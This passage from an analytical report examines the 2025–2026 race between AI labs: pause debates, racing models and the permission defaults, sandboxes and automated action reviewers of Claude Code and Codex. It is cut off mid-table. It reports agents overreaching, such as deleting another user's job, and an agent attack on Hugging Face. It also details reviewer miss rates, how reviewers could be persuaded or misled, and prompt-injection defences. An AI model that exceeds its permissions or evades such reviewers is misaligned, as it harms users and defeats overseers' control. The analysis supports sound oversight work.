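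Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that no private company should take. Zarkesh's letter, two months later, described similar reasoning.

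Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within a day. He agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He stayed at Anthropic, which he thinks is doing its best.

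People have cited Coxon's resignation as proof that Anthropic sped up the race. It is good evidence that Anthropic is in a race, because Coxon had worked at both labs and gave up a job to say so. But his posts don't mention computer use, Claude Code or any other agent product. He attributes the race to what each lab believes about the others, and the labs would have held those beliefs even if Anthropic had never sold an agent. Anthropic's products may have strengthened those beliefs, because a lab that already thinks its rivals are reckless will take a rival's lead as a reason to hurry, as Google's leaders did when Mythos appeared. Coxon also thought the race could be slowed. He expected frightening incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that July, to make it easier for American labs to reach agreements on pace.

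### How many months rivals gained

Critics often point to release dates. OpenAI released Operator 93 days after Anthropic's computer use, and Codex CLI 51 days after Claude Code's preview. These intervals can't show that Anthropic's releases caused OpenAI's, since two teams working on the same idea with similar models will finish at about the same time even if neither influenced the other.

A short interval between launches can be evidence against the claim that one prompted the other. Operator and Project Mariner followed computer use so quickly that work on both must have begun before it. This reasoning doesn't work for coding agents, because OpenAI built its May version of Codex in 49 days. A determined team could have started from nothing when Claude Code launched on 24 February and had a tool ready by 16 April. The only evidence that OpenAI didn't start from nothing is the testimony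 about its earlier goals and prototypes.

The intervals can still help bound the acceleration. Suppose a rival was already building its product, and the launch made it work *k* times as fast from then on. If the rival released its product *I* days after the launch, the same work would have taken *k* × *I* days at the old pace, so the rival gained (*k* − 1) × *I* days. This gain is zero if the launch had no effect (*k* = 1) and equals the interval if the launch doubled the rival's pace (*k* = 2).

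| Rival product | Anthropic launch before it | Interval | Gain if the pace rose by half | Gain if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | Computer use | 50 days | 25 days | 50 days |
| Operator | Computer use | 93 days | 47 days | 93 days |
| Codex CLI | Claude Code preview | 51 days | 26 days | 51 days |
| Codex, May 2025 version | Claude Code preview | 81 days | 41 days | 81 days |
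| Gemini CLI | Claude Code preview | 121 days | 61 days | 121 days |

Zero is a sensible lower bound on the time gained for all five, since there is no sign that any of these launches led a rival to hold its product back. Three months is a generous upper bound for Operator, because OpenAI would have had to work at double speed from the day of Anthropic's launch to gain that much time. It reportedly held the agent back over prompt injection instead. The true gain was probably a few weeks at most.

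The upper bound for Codex has to be looser, because the calculation assumes that work was under way, and a prototype can sit for months before anyone decides to turn it into a product. OpenAI meant to launch a coding agent during 2025, so if it had kept to that plan without pressure from Anthropic, the latest launch date was 31 December. Codex CLI came out 259 days before then, so the largest plausible speedup is about eight and a half months. Companies do miss their goals, but OpenAI had strong reasons to launch early, since it had working prototypes and good models, and competitors like Cursor were growing fast.

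The sprint suggests a smaller number. Judging from the hours the engineer describes, the team worked roughly twice a normal week for seven weeks. At an ordinary pace the work would have taken about fourteen weeks, so the sprint saved OpenAI about seven. Without the competition, OpenAI might also have decided to start later, so one to three months is a reasonable estimate of how much sooner its coding agents arrived. Claude Code caused only part of that speedup, because Cursor, Windsurf and other tools were also putting pressure on OpenAI at the time.

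These are months gained on products, but it matters more how much sooner the next models came. One way earlier products could bring models forward is by speeding up research, and the research factors above can be used to estimate this effect. If OpenAI's researchers got a good coding agent two months earlier, and it made their work 1.36 times as fast, they did 0.72 months' worth of extra research in that time. That research would have taken them about 16 days at their new speed, so the next model would arrive about 16 days earlier. With the most pessimistic figures, eight and a half months and a factor of 1.78, it would arrive less than four months earlier. Even the lower estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the agents of early 2025 were as capable as those of 2026 and ignores the internal tools that OpenAI's staff already had.

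That estimate leaves out the reorganisations of 2026, which could matter more. Simo's "code red" and Brin's campaign for recursive self-improvement changed how two of the world's largest AI developers use their staff and chips. Anthropic's success was a stated reason for the first and evidently prompted the second. How many months sooner the reorganisations will lead to more dangerous models depends on research that is still under way. They also can't be traced to a launch date, because OpenAI and Google were responding to a competitor whose agents had become better than theirs. A later launch by Anthropic would have prevented that response only if its agents had also been worse.

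## Leading, following and holding back compared

Anthropic once held a product back while it was ahead. It had the first Claude by the spring of 2022, before anyone had released a comparable chatbot, and reportedly withheld it for fear of setting off a race. That year its researchers developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit a written list of principles. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Google treated the launch as an emergency, and the race began before Anthropic had released Claude. Claude came out in March 2023, on the same day as OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.

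Holding Claude back may have delayed the race. If Anthropic had released it in the spring of 2022, and rivals had reacted as they did to ChatGPT, the race would have started six to nine months earlier. Defenders of Anthropic's later launches can still take the episode as a lesson that holding back only gives the lead to someone less worried. But it is weak evidence of what a public pause would do, because Anthropic explained its decision only in March 2023, and OpenAI and Google could not have matched a restraint they didn't know about.

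### The options open to a careful lab

A safety-focused lab has five broad options:

1. It can lead, releasing models and agents more capable than anything its rivals offer.
2. It can follow closely, building models about as good as the best but releasing them only once a rival has something comparable.
3. It can build frontier models and withhold agent products.
4. It can pause on condition that others do, either by promising to stop once they stop or by stopping first and resuming if they don't follow.
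5. It can stop developing frontier models whatever anyone else does.

Anthropic followed closely in its first years and led when it released computer use. Holding back restrains less than it seems to if the lab still sells its models, because other companies can build agents on them. Cursor and Replit were offering agents that could run on Claude before Claude Code existed. A lab that sells models but no agent gives up the income from a finished product and the choice of its permission prompts and sandbox, while other companies sell much the same capability. SSI's plan to sell nothing at all avoids this problem.

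### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of the choice between speed and safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *x* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *x* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *x*, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds another team winning.

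Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by a gap *g*, and the enmity between them is *e*. If the leader picks safety *x*, the follower can accept defeat, which it values at (1 − *e*)*x*, or cut its own safety to just under *x* − *g* and win, which it values at almost *x* − *g*. Cutting is better for the follower whenever *ex* is greater than *g*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below *g*/*e* to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that limits safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the gap lowers that chance to 40%.

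Extra teams make things worse because they bring the best two closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is full, the average risk of disaster works out as follows:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Surprisingly, teams can have more reason to cut safety when they know each other's progress. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut, because it may already be far ahead or too far behind to catch up. But when two teams know they are nearly level, they also know that a small cut will decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other on safety.

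Both results count against an early agent launch. Anthropic was an extra team from 2021, and every rival can use a released agent's published test scores to estimate how far behind it is. The effect of the gap favors launching early, since a lab with a long lead can take more safety precautions than one with a close rival.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that every team has the same enmity. If teams differ, the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, because the leader has to cut corners only when the follower is tempted to. With a gap of 0.3, the leader could be perfectly safe if the follower's enmity was also 0.3. So a careful lab in second place could do a lot of good by being willing to lose to a safe rival, provided the leader knew this and cared about safety. Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI, which Zarkesh complained about, is enmity in this sense.

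The model includes teams that differ in capability but no careful teams, and it gives them no way to make a binding agreement. A more recent paper, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is more hopeful, but it concerns governments, which can force their own companies to comply. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may breach competition law.

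### A balance for one careful lab

One lab may be safer than the rest, which the racing model leaves out but a simple calculation can include. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if a rival finishes first, *s* the risk if the careful lab does, and *p* the careful lab's chance of finishing first. If the careful lab races, everyone has less time to prepare, which adds a risk *d* for everyone. Its influence cuts the rivals' risk by *i*.

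If the careful lab stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is *ps* + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *i*) + *d*. Entering therefore helps if

*d* < *p*(*r* − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*i*.

With *r* = 0.20, *s* = 0.10, *p* = 0.4 and *i* = 0.02, the limit is 0.04 + 0.012 = 0.052. The lab does good on balance if its racing adds less than 5.2 percentage points to the risk of disaster. These numbers are illustrative, and changing them can reverse the answer:

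| Assumption | *r* | *s* | *p* | *i* | Limit on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.052 |
| The lab is much safer and rivals copy it | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.090 |
| The lab is barely safer and nobody copies it | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Hardly anyone can build the technology safely | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| The lab follows instead of leading | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.032 |

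The fourth row shows why people who are very pessimistic about AI tend to oppose Anthropic's strategy, even if they think Anthropic is the best of the labs. When every developer's risk is close to 90%, being the most careful one makes little difference.

Supporters and critics disagree least about whether *d* is above zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it a "real tension" that the race to the top works better from the front while being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading, so a follower's *i* is above zero too. Supporters and critics disagree about how large these quantities are, and most of all about the difference between *r* and *s*.

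Comparing *d* with months of acceleration requires an estimate of how much risk each lost month adds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose one year would halve the risk from 0.20 to 0.10. Each lost month would then add about 0.8 percentage points, and the limit of 0.052 would correspond to a little over six months. The 16 days by which better coding tools might have brought OpenAI's next model forward would use up less than a tenth of that. The reorganisations at OpenAI and Google in 2026 might use up far more.

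Anthropic was going to build frontier models anyway, so the comparison between leading and following is more relevant to its agent launches. With the figures above, leading raises the limit from 0.032 to 0.052, so moving from second place to first is worthwhile only if the move brings dangerous models forward by less than about two and a half months. This is much stricter than the condition for entering at all, and Anthropic hasn't published an argument that it meets this condition.

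### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people who worry about AI, published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals carry on, that worried employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

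Alexander would most like a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen. His Plan C covers the case in which it doesn't. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), careful companies widen their lead now, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and put everything into making one system safe. They release it just before their competitors catch up.

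That plan needs careful companies in the lead and worried people inside them. If both take the advice to stop, only the labs that worry least will remain, and the world is left with *r*. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes the same case in economic terms. Monitoring and delays cost money, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them, and if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but the reasoning can hold even if its author isn't independent, and the racing model supports the part about the value of a lead.

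Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a worldwide pause may well fail and that much of the hope lies in what people do if it does. But he doubts that moderate versions of SURA damage Plan C, and he argues that people who quit the labs and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Coxon's resignation is a good example, since it drew wide attention and Amodei published his first call to slow down the following weekend. However, Amodei gives other reasons for that call, so the timing is only weak evidence that the resignation prompted it.

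Buterin objects that Plan C is functionally almost the same as openly nationalist plans for American dominance in AI, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good side speed up to beat the bad side. Every lab can reason this way, including the ones Alexander fears. If they all do, no lab slows down until one has a lead, which all the others are trying to close.

Alexander answered that he had repeatedly said he wanted agreement first, and after that a pause among the most careful companies. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his argument that nobody asks Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or one nuclear power to disarm alone while its enemies keep their weapons. Pace replies with an analogy to a group of Mexican citizens who hear that drug cartels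 are arming to overthrow the government. The citizens start arming to overthrow it first, and promise to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. A government that had just stopped the cartels would hardly reward this second militia.

Pace's comparison fits better in one respect. Ukraine's army doesn't put the whole world at risk by existing, but a careful lab's own AI might, which is why the balance includes *s* and *d*. The nuclear comparison also depends on deterrence. A country's weapons can keep an enemy from using its own, but a second lab with dangerous AI doesn't obviously deter the first. However, Pace's story has a government able to disarm both militias, while Alexander is writing about a world in which no such government has acted.

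### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a pause in which a lab announces that it has stopped capability research and resumes it if the other labs don't follow. The lab moves people to alignment and products rather than dismissing them.

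A lab that paused alone would define the pause for itself. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, because the lab can choose which of its existing teams and projects the pause covers. It would then offer to adapt the definition as other labs joined.

Irving also disputes the idea that asking a company to promise to stop if others do is easier than asking it to stop first. A lab that has made such a promise has to decide whether a rival's vague announcement counts as stopping, whether the rival means it, and how the rival will interpret its response. Companies seldom act on evidence like that. Stopping first is simpler, but the lab then faces the same problem when it has to decide whether the others' response is good enough for it to stay stopped.

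The balance can show how much the right to resume matters. Let *d* be 0.02, so that entering the race lowers the risk by 0.052 − 0.02 = 0.032. A lab that stops for good loses this reduction if nobody follows. Suppose the risk would fall by 0.10 if everyone did follow. Stopping for good is then worthwhile only if the chance that everyone follows is above 0.032/(0.032 + 0.10), or 24%. Now suppose the lab instead pauses for three months, and its chance of finishing first falls from 0.4 to 0.3 if the others don't follow. That raises the risk by only 0.008, so a 7% chance that they follow is enough to justify the pause. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Alexander's argument against stopping for good and still favour Irving's pause. Alexander and Irving actually disagree about how likely rivals are to respond and how far a lab falls behind in a few months.

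The freedom that makes the pause easy also weakens it. A lab could define the pause so narrowly that it stopped very little, and a rival would have trouble checking. Commercial pressure would also push the lab to declare the experiment a failure early.

Irving's pause could be accompanied by more agent launches, since some of the researchers would move to products. That would annoy critics who object to the agents themselves. But it would fit the low-stakes argument better than what Anthropic has done so far, because people would learn how agents go wrong while the underlying models stayed about as strong.

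### How long a lead would have to last

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to press reports at the time, the revised policy instead provides for a delay if the company's leaders judge both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

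The change makes some sense, because a leader that stops can use the time until the others catch up, whereas if a follower stops, the leader carries on and nobody is safer. This is close to Alexander's Plan C. But the change also gives a company a new reason to get ahead if it wants to be able to delay, and it makes the delay depend on a judgement that the company's executives have a commercial interest in avoiding.

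According to CA23, Anthropic's conduct reveals a similar strategy. The strategy is to race to the most capable AI that the company believes it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then use the results to build much more powerful systems. CA23 expects the lead to last less than a month. At the rate assumed above, a month of safety work lowers the risk from 0.20 to about 0.19. If nothing else made Anthropic's AI safer than its rivals', the limit on *d* would drop from 0.052 to 0.015.

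CA23's estimate is a forecast, but recent experience makes it plausible. OpenAI took the lead in computer use in September 2026, and neither company has stayed clearly ahead in agents for long. A lab that plans to use its lead to pause has to know how long the lead is and when the dangerous stage begins. Otherwise it could use up the lead before it has the systems it most needs to study, or pause only after it has built them.

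Anthropic has two possible answers. First, its AI could be safer for reasons unrelated to a last-minute pause, and CA23 grants that Claude models show less everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. Second, more research may now be possible in a month, because agents that can run experiments around the clock could do in weeks what took people a year, at least on problems with a clear score. But rivals' agents would speed up too, and there may be no clear score for the hardest question, which is whether a system much more capable than its makers is trustworthy.

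If the careful labs paused together, as Alexander hopes, only their lead over everyone else would matter. That lead could be longer than their lead over each other, and a pause might extend it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. If American labs slowed down, there would be less to copy. The usual objection, that a pause lets followers catch up, assumes that the followers wouldn't slow down as a result.

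Nate Soares objects that the question treats the race as given. If a careful lab must do all it can to change the circumstances, as he argues, telling the public how large the danger is would be an obvious start. Soares, writing as So8res, describes a television interview in September 2026 in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon was not mainly concerned about Anthropic, which Coxon soon denied. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

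Anthropic claims that it needs the lead to be heard, and how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks in public is a fair test of that claim. When he called for rules on television but played down the reason for them, he made less use of his position than he could have. But he has also written about the risks at length, and the proposals he has put his name to matter more than one evasive moment on television.

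### Proposals to slow everybody

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They treat restraint as something people have to prepare for, as does Carlsmith (2026) in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, names "capability restraint" as one of three things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risk.

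Amodei took up the phrase in September. In his first essay he wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

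Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. The second and third depend on others agreeing, so Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown without offering to slow Anthropic unilaterally.

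Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to his proposal for a coordinated slowdown. Karpf still thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when he made the proposal. Amodei says one advantage of this approach is that companies wouldn't have to sacrifice their commercial position, but this also means the company in front would keep its lead.

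OpenAI's answer was to publish its models' perplexity losses, the text-prediction scores discussed in Zarkesh's letter. These scores could be the basis for a common limit on progress, and they are easier to compare across companies than evaluators' opinions. But labs teach models to use computers and write software largely through reinforcement learning, after the initial training that perplexity reflects. A lab could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much more capable.

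The disclosure also carried a risk, because in the racing model a lab makes the race more dangerous by revealing how capable its models are. But an agreement on pace can't work unless the labs know how capable each other's models are. OpenAI went first, so it took the risk without being sure that an agreement would follow. Amodei's embedded evaluators would avoid some of that risk, because they could confirm that a lab was keeping its word without telling its rivals how far ahead it was.

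Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, turned the plan into principles for legislation. They include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a more general control on the pace of frontier development. He also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, a clear change from the draft that leaked the month before. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

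Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed much of this but not the theory behind it. He argues that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead a race to the top, it draws others into both races, and that its standard of safety is still too low to justify this. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic hasn't slowed down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Some of that period must predate Amodei's first essay, and any slowdown after it would take time to show. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run since then.

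The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's plan is close to Irving's conditional pause, applied to a whole country, whereas under Amodei's plan the leading labs keep building while governments negotiate the terms.

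## Which default settings changed

A company can change its own product's default settings at any time, without the agreement among many parties that an industry-wide slowdown needs. Because many users never choose their own settings, the defaults determine how much freedom most agents have. Defaults are also good evidence of Anthropic's influence on its rivals. Companies document them, often with dates, so anyone can check whether rivals copied Anthropic's choices, ignored them or made the same choices first.

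### What Claude Code and Codex allowed at first

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every file edit and nearly every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative". Developers who tired of the prompts could turn them off by starting the program with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

OpenAI's first default was nearly identical to Claude Code's. Codex CLI started in a mode called Suggest, in which it could read files but needed approval for every edit and for any command that did more than read, according to the instructions OpenAI published with the tool. For users who wanted fewer interruptions, Codex's Full Auto mode edited files and ran commands without asking, but inside a sandbox that had no network access and covered only the current folder. Claude Code's flag removed the prompts without adding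 another safeguard.

When OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex in May 2025, the model had no network access. OpenAI listed this as a protection against both prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes.

Over the summer of 2025, OpenAI made the sandbox part of Codex's default settings on users' own machines. In June, Codex still started in Suggest mode. By late August, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), it started in a mode called Auto, which let it edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking but required approval to go outside the folder or use the network. By October, every session started in a sandbox, and, according to OpenAI's *README / docs refactor (#2724)* (2025), Codex could only read files until the user marked a project as trusted.

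OpenAI's default settings stopped requiring approval for routine edits about a year before Anthropic's did. OpenAI replaced those prompts with a technical limit and accepted some inconvenience, since programmers often download software and each download now needed approval. It also limited web searches. As of March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes Codex as searching a stored index of web pages by default instead of the live web, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new instructions to the agent.

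Claude Code gained a sandbox in October 2025, about six months after Codex CLI. Anthropic released it as a beta that users turned on by typing `/sandbox`. It let commands write only to the working folder and sent their network traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that connected only to approved sites. Users still had to turn it on in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes fairly lenient settings even for those who did:

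- Commands in the sandbox could read almost every file on the computer.
- If the sandbox failed to start, for instance because a Linux package was missing, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran the commands without it.
- If a command failed because of the sandbox, Claude could ask to run it again outside.

Users could tighten all three settings, but had to know about them.

So the follower set the stricter technical limit, at least on macOS and Linux. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that Codex at first had no sandbox on Windows, so users there had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI has since built one. Claude Code's sandbox did not yet run directly on Windows in May 2026.

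| Date | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Asks before edits and most commands; no sandbox | |
| April 2025 | | Asks before edits and most commands; optional Full Auto mode with a sandbox and no network |
| By late August 2025 | | Works freely in the project folder; asks before leaving it or using the network |
| October 2025 | Optional sandbox | Every session starts in a sandbox |
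| March 2026 | Optional automated reviewer (auto mode) | |
| April 2026 | | Optional automated reviewer (Auto-review) |
| 14 August 2026 | Automated reviewer by default on individual and Team plans | |
| September 2026 | | A person still approves requests to leave the sandbox by default |
| By December 2026 | Automated reviewer by default on all plans | |

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic chose auto mode, and not the sandbox, as its eventual replacement for permission prompts. The company released it as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent requests an action:

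1. Some actions always run at once. They include reading and searching files, which can't change anything, and narrow commands the user has approved in advance, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad approvals, such as one for every Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Developers usually keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect an edit later and undo it.
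3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its first stage answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs.
4. If the first stage says "block", a second stage examines the same material, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision.
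5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the rule. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the user back in.

At launch, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It removes the tool results because a web page or file may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

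Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, it can't always tell whether the agent looked something up or invented it, as when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID. But when Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

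Anthropic's strict consent rules treat whatever the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at the company, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

Before the March launch, Anthropic tested the whole system on 10,000 actions that its employees' agents had requested. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer also missed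 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it should not go.

The second stage accounts for many of these misses. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevented about 800 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions but more than doubled the number of overreaching actions that got through. A company that cared only about preventing harm would have left out the second stage, but many users would then probably have turned the reviewer off.

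In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to tidy up a set of proposed changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who read each one carefully. In March the mode was optional, so the careful readers could leave it off.

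### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI added its own automated reviewer to Codex in late April 2026. The reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the limits on files and networks stay the same, and a model answers the requests that a person would otherwise answer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three requests reached a person.

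| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
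| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| When it stops the agent | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's lower miss rate comes from artificial cases, which tend to be more clear-cut than real ones, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases in three categories, but 90.2% once the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let the additional cases through because they were not serious enough to block. They also warn that testers had misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

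The sandbox matters more than any difference between the two reviewers. If a Codex agent doesn't request to run a command outside the sandbox, the command stays inside it, however badly the agent behaves. If a Claude Code user hasn't turned the sandbox on, the reviewer is the main barrier between a command and the rest of the computer, and a single wrong approval can do lasting damage. But Codex's reviewer never examines commands inside the sandbox, so an agent could wreck the project folder, although Codex limits the damage by making the project's version history read-only.

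In May 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and said that it had put most of its engineering effort into containment, meaning limits on what an agent can do. This is a good argument for turning the sandbox on by default, which Anthropic had not done for Claude Code on users' own machines.

### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Users who had already set a different mode kept it. Large organisations and developers who paid through the API stayed on manual approval at first, so that administrators could review the change. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for the current version of Claude Code, in the command line and the VS Code editor. The reviewer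 still can't approve a few actions, such as deleting certain critical folders.

In the last week of October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change well beyond programmers. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the test results it published cover only Claude Code. This could matter a lot, because a developer can usually recover a damaged file from version control, while someone who has asked Claude to reorganise a folder of invoices may have no earlier copy. A developer is also more likely to understand what the agent did.

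Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change. Agents that stop less often get more done, and business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes than those not using it. Some of that gap is probably due to the heaviest users adopting the mode first. But Anthropic defended the new default mainly on safety grounds, with a large study of how well people review commands.

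### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode's reviewer.

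The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases only the reviewer blocked the command, and in six cases only the tester did. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
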